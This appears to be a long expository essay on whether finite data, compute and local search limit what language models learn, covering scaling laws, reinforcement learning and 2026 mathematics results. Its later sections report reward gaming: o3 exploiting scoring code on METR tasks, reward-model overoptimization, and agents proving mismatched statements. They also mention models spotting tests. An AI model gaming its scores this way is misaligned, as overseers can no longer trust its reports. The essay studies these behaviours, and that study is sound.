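Suppose a test flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin a. Making the flagged continuations less likely then lowers the average loss by at least a²/4k per token. So if slightly enlarging the model no longer lowers its loss by that much, the model must already pass every test of a given size to within that margin. This holds even if the tests are unknown and aren't used in training.

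The guaranteed reductions in loss can be tiny. If a test on 100-token passages flags the model's text 10 percentage points more often than real text, correcting the fault is guaranteed to reduce the loss by only 0.000025 nats per token. This is about 300 times smaller than the average error of the scaling formula discussed earlier, so correcting a serious fault might not visibly change the loss curve.

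The number of such corrections is finite. A model that starts 2 nats per token above the floor can make at most 80,000 of them at that margin and length. But someone can always devise a longer or stricter test, and passing it may take a larger model. The model size the theorem allows grows in proportion to the size of the test, and halving the margin multiplies it by 16.

Cao and Vempala proved this for recurrent networks, assuming that training finds the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not do. The theorem also allows running time to grow exponentially with k, so it doesn't conflict with the difficulty of factoring. A small test can check that two factors multiply to the right number, but a model that passes the test may need an impractical amount of time to find the factors.

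### How fast learnable structure grows

Pseudorandom data can keep the loss high while containing almost nothing to learn. But Finzi and colleagues also proved that there is no maximum amount of structure that an efficient observer might have to learn, provided there are one-way functions that resist even attackers with some help prepared in advance.

The proof uses data in which each item is a random string of m bits, followed by a pseudorandom function's value for that string. The function depends on a secret m-bit key, and a program that stores the key can predict the value perfectly. Without the key, a short program can predict well for only a negligible share of the possible keys. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, so together they cannot predict well for every key. For at least one key, therefore, the best program must be longer than log₂ m bits.

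The proof guarantees unlimited growth, but only at a very slow rate. Each item is about 5m bits long, so doubling its length adds one bit to the guaranteed structure. At five trillion bits, the guarantee is about 40 bits. The true amount may be much larger, but the proof doesn't provide a key that shows it. A program that stored the key would also gain something more like a password than a concept.

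Scaling laws suggest much faster growth for text. In the formula given at the start, the part of the loss due to limited data is (D/D₀)^−b, where D is the number of training tokens. From this formula and their loss-curve estimate, Finzi and colleagues obtained

epiplexity ≈ b/(1 − b) × D × (D/D₀)^−b

For a fixed data set of size D, extra computing raises the estimate only up to the limit given by this formula. Below that limit, the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured imply that ten times the computing gives about 1.5 times the structure. The limit rises in proportion to D^(1 − b), so with their exponent of b = 0.28, ten times the data raises the limit by a factor of 10^0.72, or about 5.2.

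| Amount of data | Loss due to limited data | Estimated structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 145 |

All figures are relative to the first row. The structure grows without limit while the loss due to limited data shrinks towards zero. Unlike the theorem, this is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

The extrapolation also conflicts with Solomonoff's limit if the source has a law of finite length. Under the scaling law, the total excess loss over all tokens keeps growing as D^(1 − b), whereas the ideal predictor's total never exceeds about K bits. The growth would have to stop for a learner with enough computing power. It could continue if the learner never has enough computing power to use the shortest description of the source, or if human writing keeps reflecting new developments that no fixed law covers. None of the theorems determines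 which of these is true of real text.

Growth in structure also doesn't have to be useful, since a longer list of facts can raise epiplexity as readily as a new theory can. Mathematics offers a more promising case. One could go through all mathematical statements in order of length, writing a 1 for each statement that has a proof at most a thousand times as long as itself and a 0 for each one that doesn't. A short program can produce this sequence by trying every possible proof up to that length, so Solomonoff's predictor would lose only a modest number of bits on it in total. A predictor that can't search so many proofs would have to rely on better methods, and a new theorem or technique could improve its predictions for a whole class of statements. Nobody has proved that the supply of such techniques is endless, or that training on the sequence would find them.

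## The argument that data, compute and search cap prediction

Even if there is an endless supply of techniques that would lower the loss, a technique that no training run finds adds nothing to what AI systems can do. The sceptical case against unbounded progress rests on this gap between what would improve prediction and what a real run achieves. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Every training run has finite data, computing power and time.
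2. Each addition of data or computing lowers the loss by less than the one before.
3. Training is a local search, which finds solutions it can reach from its starting point and not the best solution that exists.
4. Therefore no run drives the loss to its lowest possible value.
5. Therefore claims about an optimal predictor don't describe real systems.

Nobody disputes the first premise. How much the argument matters depends on how far short of the optimum a model stops. The gap could be so small that it hardly matters, or so large that we can infer little about the model from the optimum.

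### The cost of halving the loss

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, plots the losses of models with between 100,000 and 175 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power of the computing used, and the trend continued for two orders of magnitude beyond earlier experiments with only slight deviations. The fitted formula is the one that Branwen used, in which the loss is proportional to C^−0.048 and C is the computing used in training. Halving the loss requires multiplying C by a factor k for which k^−0.048 = ½. This gives

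k = 2^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.9 million

The slightly higher figure of 2.2 million given earlier comes from rounding the target loss down.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes an entropy floor, gives a much smaller number. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the computing C is roughly 6ND. If a developer divides C between model size and data in the best way, the reducible loss is proportional to

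C^−(ab/(a + b))

where a and b are the exponents for model size and data. The original fit has a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, so the combined exponent is 0.155 and halving the reducible loss takes 88 times as much computing. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponents are 0.348 and 0.366. The combined exponent is then 0.178, and halving takes 49 times as much computing, spent on a model 7.3 times as large and 6.7 times as much data.

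The factor of 49 is for halving the reducible part of the loss, while the factor of 1.9 million is for halving the total. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss was 1.97 nats per token, with a floor of 1.82 and a reducible part of 0.16. Using 49 times as much compute would halve the reducible part, which would lower the total loss by only 4%. The formula without a floor predicts a fall of 17% for the same increase. With the floor included, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of 1.97 is far below 1.82.

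Leaving out the floor also makes the exponent smaller, because the total loss falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part. When the reducible part is 27% of the total, a combined exponent of 0.178 gives the total an exponent of 0.178 × 0.27 = 0.048, as in the GPT-3 formula. The two formulas can therefore agree over a limited range but give very different predictions for larger models.

The factor of 49 is uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide computing between model size and data, but it doesn't determine how much computing a lower loss takes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the losses of small transformers and obtained an exponent of 0.093. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes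 about 1,700 times as much computing. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and they used different data and a different tokenizer.

The computing needed to reduce loss also varies with the subject. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and measured their loss on exam questions. With one set of training data, a hundredfold increase in computing lowered the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics, and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on the humanities. If those rates continued, halving the loss would take about 1,200 times as much computing for science and mathematics, but about 110 times for the humanities. A single exponent for all text hides such differences. A model can be close to its practical limit in one field while improving quickly in another.

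### How much text and computing there is

If the corrected fit holds at larger scales, repeatedly halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would require the following:

| Halvings | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| 1 | 0.078 | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 0.039 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
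| 3 | 0.020 | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 0.010 | 200 trillion | 2,700 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Text was not yet the main limit in 2020. GPT-3's developers had 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages and used less than half of them. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and for the value of repeating text. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI's account of the study gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. On the central estimate, the text runs out shortly before the third halving, and even the upper end of the interval is too small for the fourth.

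New writing adds little to the supply of data. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told Semafor (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*) that data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the amount used for training by 200%. At 7% a year, it takes 28 years to accumulate the 6.7 times as much data that each halving requires.

Computing power has grown much faster than text. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is between the first and second halvings in the table. If that growth continued, a run could reach the third halving about three years after Grok 4 and the fourth after about five and a half.

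That pace will be hard to maintain. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Chip supply is another constraint. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grew fivefold each year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, the share of the world's AI computing needed for that run would double every year.

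The physical limit is much higher. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, a year of the world's electricity, about 10²⁰ joules, would power some 3 × 10³⁷ operations at Landauer's minimum, or about 70 billion runs the size of Grok 4's. By the corrected fit, a single run using all these operations would halve the reducible loss only about six more times. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year would add fewer than three halvings. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get below Landauer's minimum, but present hardware is far above it and improves slowly. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improves about 1.34-fold a year, so if the computing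 used in the largest run grew fivefold a year, its energy use would rise 3.7-fold a year.

Developers also choose not to train for the lowest loss their budgets allow. They train a smaller model on far more data than the formula recommends for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This matters when the model has to serve many users and may go through reinforcement learning, which requires it to produce a great deal of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate that the leading models are trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount. Under the corrected fit, a model trained on Chinchilla's budget with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data would have a reducible loss of 0.21 nats instead of 0.16.

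The table therefore supports the first two premises. At late-2026 scale, models trained only on human writing could plausibly achieve one or two more halvings, but not four. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages will slow AI progress without stopping it, but its argument is about AI development as a whole, which can draw on sources other than existing text.

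### What a local search can miss

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, or roughly 100,000 steps. At each step, gradient descent adjusted 175 billion parameters. If each parameter had only two possible settings, the number of combinations would have about 53 billion digits. Training can compare only a tiny fraction of these, so the result depends on the initial settings and on which changes appear to reduce the loss at each step.

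In several experiments described earlier, a lower loss was possible but training did not reach it. Tao and Barkeshli's networks stalled on hard random number generators until the researchers started them from a network trained on an easier version. Teoh and colleagues' networks learned to look up the next point on a path and then failed to learn to plan the route. In both cases, changing the training procedure let a network of the same general kind solve the problem, so the obstacle was the search, not the network's size.

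Finding the best settings can be difficult even with very few parameters. The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has five adjustable numbers, and the program that fitted them stopped before reaching the best values. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to how the program combined errors. It averaged them over the data points instead of summing them, so it treated the remaining improvements as negligible. The faulty fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected one agrees with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

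It is also hard to tell a bad method from one that nobody has tuned properly. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with plain gradient descent when each batch held more than 128 examples. Researchers had long considered this method inferior to Adam, a version that adapts the step size for each parameter. More recent work found only a small difference between them with the right settings.

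The table of halvings would not show a fault that affects every run equally. If gradient descent misses some regularity in text at every scale, the fitted constant E includes the resulting loss, along with the loss from anything the type of network can't represent. The reducible loss in the table is then the distance to the best result of the current method, which is smaller than the distance to a perfect predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor at about 0.46 bits per byte, which is lower than the corrected E of 0.5 to 0.7 bits per character. The difference is consistent with such a fault, but the two figures also come from different kinds of text.

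The fourth step of the argument therefore holds. But the results on modular addition show that gradient descent, though a local search, sometimes finds an elegant general solution. The third premise implies that training may not find a better predictor even if one exists, but we can't infer from it which abstractions training will fail to reach.

### Kulveit's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky called the training task of GPT models harder than being a human, and he thought it would be surprising if models trained on such a different task ended up thinking as people do. Jan Kulveit objected that we can learn little about a system from the difficulty of the task it is trying to do.

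Kulveit first argued that human brains also have a prediction task of unlimited difficulty. Brains work partly to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input. A physicist who analyses data from a particle collider sees the results on a screen, so predicting those sights perfectly would require understanding the collisions. Without limits on resources, predicting the signals from a human retina and predicting the next word on the internet are about equally hard, because either would eventually require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. People remain far from that, so what they and language models learn must depend on the data they receive, the way they are built and the resources they have.

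When a system's resources are limited, some improvements in prediction aren't worth the capacity they use. The large reward for predicting winning lottery numbers doesn't enable people to do it. Similarly, a model could lower its loss by predicting a person's random slips or invented words, but it would probably do better to use its capacity elsewhere. Kulveit added that systematic errors may be easiest to predict by imitating the process that produced them. Resource limits can therefore push a model either towards human ways of thinking or away from them, and the training objective alone doesn't determine which.

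Yudkowsky replied that he had not compared the task with every possible description of what a brain does. He said the objective still rewards abilities beyond the human level, which was enough to answer people who think that imitation has no use for them. Kulveit accepted this.

Kulveit illustrated the argument by offering a million dollars for a proof, within five minutes, of a famous conjecture in computer science, and asking whether the offer had made anyone smarter. Another participant answered that they had predicted their own senses quite well for those five minutes, since they were sitting in a quiet room, and that closing their eyes made it easier still. People can choose surroundings that are easy to predict, but a model in pretraining can't choose its text, so it keeps meeting problems that it fails to predict, and training adjusts it after each failure. This gives it more pressure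 to improve than a person in a quiet room has, although it may still have no means of solving some of those problems.

The two arguments are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about what the objective rewards and Kulveit's is about what a limited system learns. Kulveit also observed that human brains don't multiply in size every few months. Networks can, so the limits on what they learn can move quickly, and this matters more for forecasting than the unlimited difficulty of the task.

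### How far away the cap could be

Finite resources imply a limit on what a model can learn, but the limit may lie far above human ability. People also have finite lives and memories and can't search all possible theories, yet physics advanced beyond Newton, so finiteness alone doesn't imply a low limit. Pretraining may not be able to achieve the same progress, because people got further partly by running experiments and leaving their results to others, which a single pretraining run can't do. Still, small language models have already outperformed neuroscientists at picking out the real results of experiments, so the limit is above expert level in at least one narrow task.

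A small remaining loss can also leave room for a large gain, as with the rare rules described earlier. The 0.02 nats per token left at the third halving would be enough to save one bit on one token in 35, so the table doesn't show what a model with that average loss could do.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord regards the scaling laws as evidence of poor but predictable returns. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computing as the model before. By the formula without a floor, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 18%, but users saw a clear leap in quality each time. Ord accepts that practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, which is why companies have been willing to pay.

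Better methods also raise the cap. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements reduced the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 times the computing, that saving is worth about 2.6 halvings. This substantial gain is comparable to all that the remaining stock of text would allow after Chinchilla, but it doesn't remove the cap.

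### Whether a new method has changed the exponent

A lower constant lets developers reach the same loss with less computing. Improving the exponent also reduces the computing needed for every later improvement, and the saving grows without limit as scale increases. If a new abstraction could improve the exponent, the figures in the table would no longer be a reliable guide to future progress.

Ord argues that ordinary progress in algorithms has not changed how steeply the computing requirement grows with accuracy. In an early scaling law, the loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, but Ord notes that this changes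 only the constant in front, and computer scientists don't regard a problem as solved when an impractical method becomes three times faster.

The 20th power depends on counting the floor as inaccuracy. If accuracy instead means one divided by the reducible loss, the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues give a power of about 6.5 and the corrected exponents give about 5.6, which are both still steep. Ord considers the later Chinchilla results even worse than a power law because the total loss bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but a constant floor alone would cause this bend.

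Most estimates of progress can't show whether the exponent has changed, because they assume it hasn't. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's ability as a straight line against the logarithm of its training compute. Its main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the whole line without changing its slope. Better algorithms might instead make the line steeper, and so help more at larger scales, but the paper leaves that possibility for future work.

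Gundlach and colleagues tested it directly by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. These two gaps imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 19-fold each time the reducible loss halves, and that the LSTM's exponent was about 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the transformer. An extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 budget given by the trend among notable models, implies that switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

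The researchers then removed four later improvements from the transformer, including its modern activation functions and way of encoding word positions. The exponent hardly changed. Most of the individual post-2017 improvements they tested saved less than a factor of two at any scale. Better advice on dividing the budget between model size and data did save more at larger scales, but it did so by correcting an error in the allocation, without changing the exponent.

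So the exponent has probably changed once. The evidence is not conclusive, since the largest LSTM in the experiment had about 20 million parameters, the factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, and nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, but other studies found that architecture made little difference to the exponent.

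The result also explains how progress can look endless when it isn't. A series of ever larger transformers with the latest design would appear to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold. The 63% comes from one invention combined with growing computing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention with a better exponent may look unremarkable or even harmful in small experiments, so a shortage of computing could also prevent researchers from recognising it.

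Data may offer another route. Gundlach and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which carefully selecting training examples made the error fall faster than any power law, although in practice most historical web collections differed in efficiency by less than a factor of three. Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests, newer data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they suspect that selecting data matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. They also warn that this source of improvement is finite, because most of the collections come from the same crawl of the web. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what looks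 like progress in algorithms may come from better data and a few inventions that bring gains at large scale.

The hopeful argument is that a model which forms a new abstraction during pretraining will then learn faster, so its loss will fall more steeply. None of the above is an example of this, because people invented the transformer and selected the data. If every abstraction sped up later learning by a similar amount, the measured exponent would already include the effect. If the effect grew, the loss curve would bend downwards, but the curves for GPT-3 and its smaller versions, which span many orders of magnitude, show no clear bend of that kind. The effect could be confined to a small field and not show up in the average loss, like the rare skills in the quantization model, but so far this is only a possibility and has not been observed.

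### Arguments that start from a perfect optimum

The fifth step of the sceptical argument matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some reasoning about alignment starts by imagining a system that perfectly optimises its objective, then works out what that system would be like. This can lead to reassuring conclusions. For example, someone might argue that a perfect predictor of human text would continue any text as a human would, so a model trained on prediction can't have harmful aims that the people who wrote the text lack. It can also lead to alarming ones, such as that a language model will become a superhuman manipulator because a perfect predictor would have to understand every reader's weaknesses.

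Both inferences are about a system that no training run produces. The reassuring one is especially weak because safety often depends on rare situations. Suppose that one token in a million occurs in a dangerous kind of situation, and that a model's loss there is 5 nats higher than a perfect predictor's. This raises the model's average loss by only 0.000005 nats, 1,600 times less than the typical error of a good scaling formula. As Li and Teng showed, a predictor very close to the optimum on average can differ greatly from it in rare situations.

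The alarming inference fails for the reason Kulveit gave. A limited model's capacity may go to other improvements that take less capacity or are useful more often, or training may never produce the ability. There is still reason for concern, because a model doesn't have to be a perfect predictor to manipulate people better than anyone else can. The first four steps place no limit on any particular ability, and a dangerous one could appear well before the average loss stops falling.

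The fifth step is therefore right if it means that a real model will differ from the ideal predictor, but that difference doesn't make reasoning about the objective useless. We can still consider what further training would reward, starting from the model as it is. For instance, if training text contains many lies, a model that can't yet recognise them can lower its loss by learning to do so, whether or not any model ever reaches the optimum. Theorems that allow for a stated shortfall, such as Cao and Vempala's result about tests for model-written text, are also safer to apply than those that assume none.

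Researchers then have to measure whether training produces the rewarded ability. Held and colleagues did this with questions about a model's own conduct, such as whether it would seek influence or resist correction. As compute increased, their models became relatively more likely to give answers associated with capability and influence, but not those associated with working against people. The models were small, and an answer is weak evidence of how a system will act. But the trends were measured in trained models, and the two kinds of answer changed differently even though every model had the same objective.

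## Whether the cap holds for objectives other than prediction

The sceptical argument covers any objective, so it should also apply to a system that learns from reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because nobody has to write an example of a good attempt, the stock of human text limits this training much less than it limits pretraining. Computing power and the search for good parameters still limit it.

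### Learning from a checker

Reward is easiest to supply when a program can check the answer. Computer code either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Suppose that a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. In a common method, the parameters then move in the direction

Σ (reward of the attempt − average reward) × gradient of log p(attempt)

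Here p(attempt) is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote. If four of the 64 attempts are right, the average reward is 1/16, so each right attempt has a weight of 15/16 and each wrong one −1/16. If all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has only a 0.006% chance of solving it in a batch of 64.

Reinforcement learning is also a local search, because it can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. Each attempt judged right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, however many thousands of tokens the model wrote, whereas prediction gives a loss at every token. Pretraining is therefore a valuable starting point, because it makes the first successes common enough to reinforce.

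Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a pretrained model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, without human-written examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The same year, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that reinforcement learning could reach expert level given the right feedback. He added that this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

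The reward on a fixed set of problems has a ceiling, much as the prediction loss on a text has an entropy floor. Once the model solves every problem, the average reward is 1 and the model learns nothing more from training on them. Further progress requires harder problems. Mathematics can provide these indefinitely, because a proof checker works just as well on theorems that nobody has proved before.

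### Structure from rules and computation

In competitive games, a system can get harder problems through self-play, in which it plays against itself and so always faces an opponent of its own strength. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018. From a board position, its network estimates the probability of each move and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network would pick without searching. The network then trains to predict the search's choice and the result of the game, so each round of training makes the next search stronger.

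AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so what the network had learned replaced a lot of search.

Finzi and colleagues point out that older measures of information can't account for what the network learned. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by Kolmogorov complexity the network learned next to nothing, apart from the effects of random choices in training. But a player with limited computing power can't work out every game from the rules, so it needs the concept of a strong position, much as an observer with limited computing power needs the concept of a glider in the Game of Life.

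Some of AlphaZero's ideas were apparently new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the network's activity for patterns that human games did not contain, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters tried such positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions. The sample is tiny, but the study is rare direct evidence that training on reward produced concepts that experts lacked and could learn.

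Chess is a favourable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly with very little computation. But no player can improve beyond perfect play, so even unlimited self-play would eventually stop producing new lessons.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers also train language models on text that other models have written. A model seems to have nothing to learn from predicting its own output, because its probabilities already match the source exactly and its loss is already as low as possible. In practice it sees only a finite sample, so it loses some of the rare cases and passes its errors on. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

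Zenil and colleagues argue that repeated training becomes improvement only when something independent of the model corrects it, such as new observations, experiments or a proof checker. In their simplest case, a fraction α of each generation's training data comes from the real source and the rest from the previous model. The share of the original error that remains after t generations is

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

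Suppose the fraction of real data is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. After 99 generations only a hundredth of the error remains, even though the last generation used 1% real data. If the fractions shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Outside correction can therefore become steadily rarer without progress stopping, provided it doesn't decline too quickly.

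A checker can take the place of real data. If a model writes 1,000 solutions and 50 pass, training on those 50 makes it more likely to write correct ones. The solutions contain no information beyond the problem and the rules, but finding them took computation that the model no longer has to repeat. Finzi and colleagues see this as why model-made data can add learnable structure. Zenil and colleagues warn that without an independent check, a rising score may mean only that the models' outputs increasingly agree.

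### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reward can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, pretraining may still set the limit on what it can ever do. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

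1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (k = 256). A large k therefore tests whether an ability is present at all, while k = 1 tests whether it is reliable.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models already gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Reinforcement learning had apparently concentrated the models on methods they already had and made some rarer methods less accessible. Learning from a stronger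 model's written solutions, however, did extend the range of problems the models could solve.

Lucky guesses can inflate such counts. In one competition that Yue and colleagues used, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. They read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck can't explain the whole result.

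The main reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles the original model failed every attempt, while the trained one succeeded almost every time. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weak, and stayed the same or shrank on some mathematics tests where the original had been strong. The two studies are therefore compatible. Brief training on familiar kinds of problem mostly improves reliability, while longer training on unfamiliar kinds can add abilities that the original model did not show in any feasible number of attempts.

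The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If a proof takes 100 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 95% per step, about one attempt in 170 would succeed. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now write a proof that it could not have written in practice before.

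In 2026 the leading developers still described the role of reinforcement learning differently. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats it as one of several ways to bring out abilities already latent in the pretrained model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more weight on how much ability reinforcement learning adds while prediction loss barely changes. Both descriptions fit the 100-step example.

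### When the score stops tracking the goal

Many goals have no exact checker. For these, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This creates a different kind of limit, because a system can keep raising the score after its answers have started getting worse.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Real human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model took the place of people and defined the true score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its judgements. The researchers then optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. When they generated n answers and kept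 the one that the imitation rated highest, the gain in true score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, choosing the best of six answers gains about 0.8. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from and falls back to 0.8 with 24 million. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, gain = d × (α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak but did not remove it. Past the peak, extra computing makes the system less useful, so this limit differs from one caused by a shortage of computing.

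Exact checkers make a score a better measure of the goal, but a model can still score well without achieving the goal. In June 2025 the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed.

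Formal proofs are harder to fake, but someone still has to state the problem correctly. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website launched in November 2026 where volunteers' AI agents attempt open problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some agents produced valid proofs of statements that did not match the intended problem. They may not have been looking for a loophole, since the checker accepts any correct proof, even of the wrong statement.

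*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's warning that flawed reward environments can directly produce agents that chase scores. It also reports that Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Better pretraining may therefore reduce the problem, but the ratings are harder to interpret because stronger models are also more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

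### The mathematics of 2026

The sceptical argument is weakest in mathematics, which has an endless supply of problems and an unusually good way to check solutions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

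Larger results followed. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework for the forces between elementary particles, is well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of a famous prize problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

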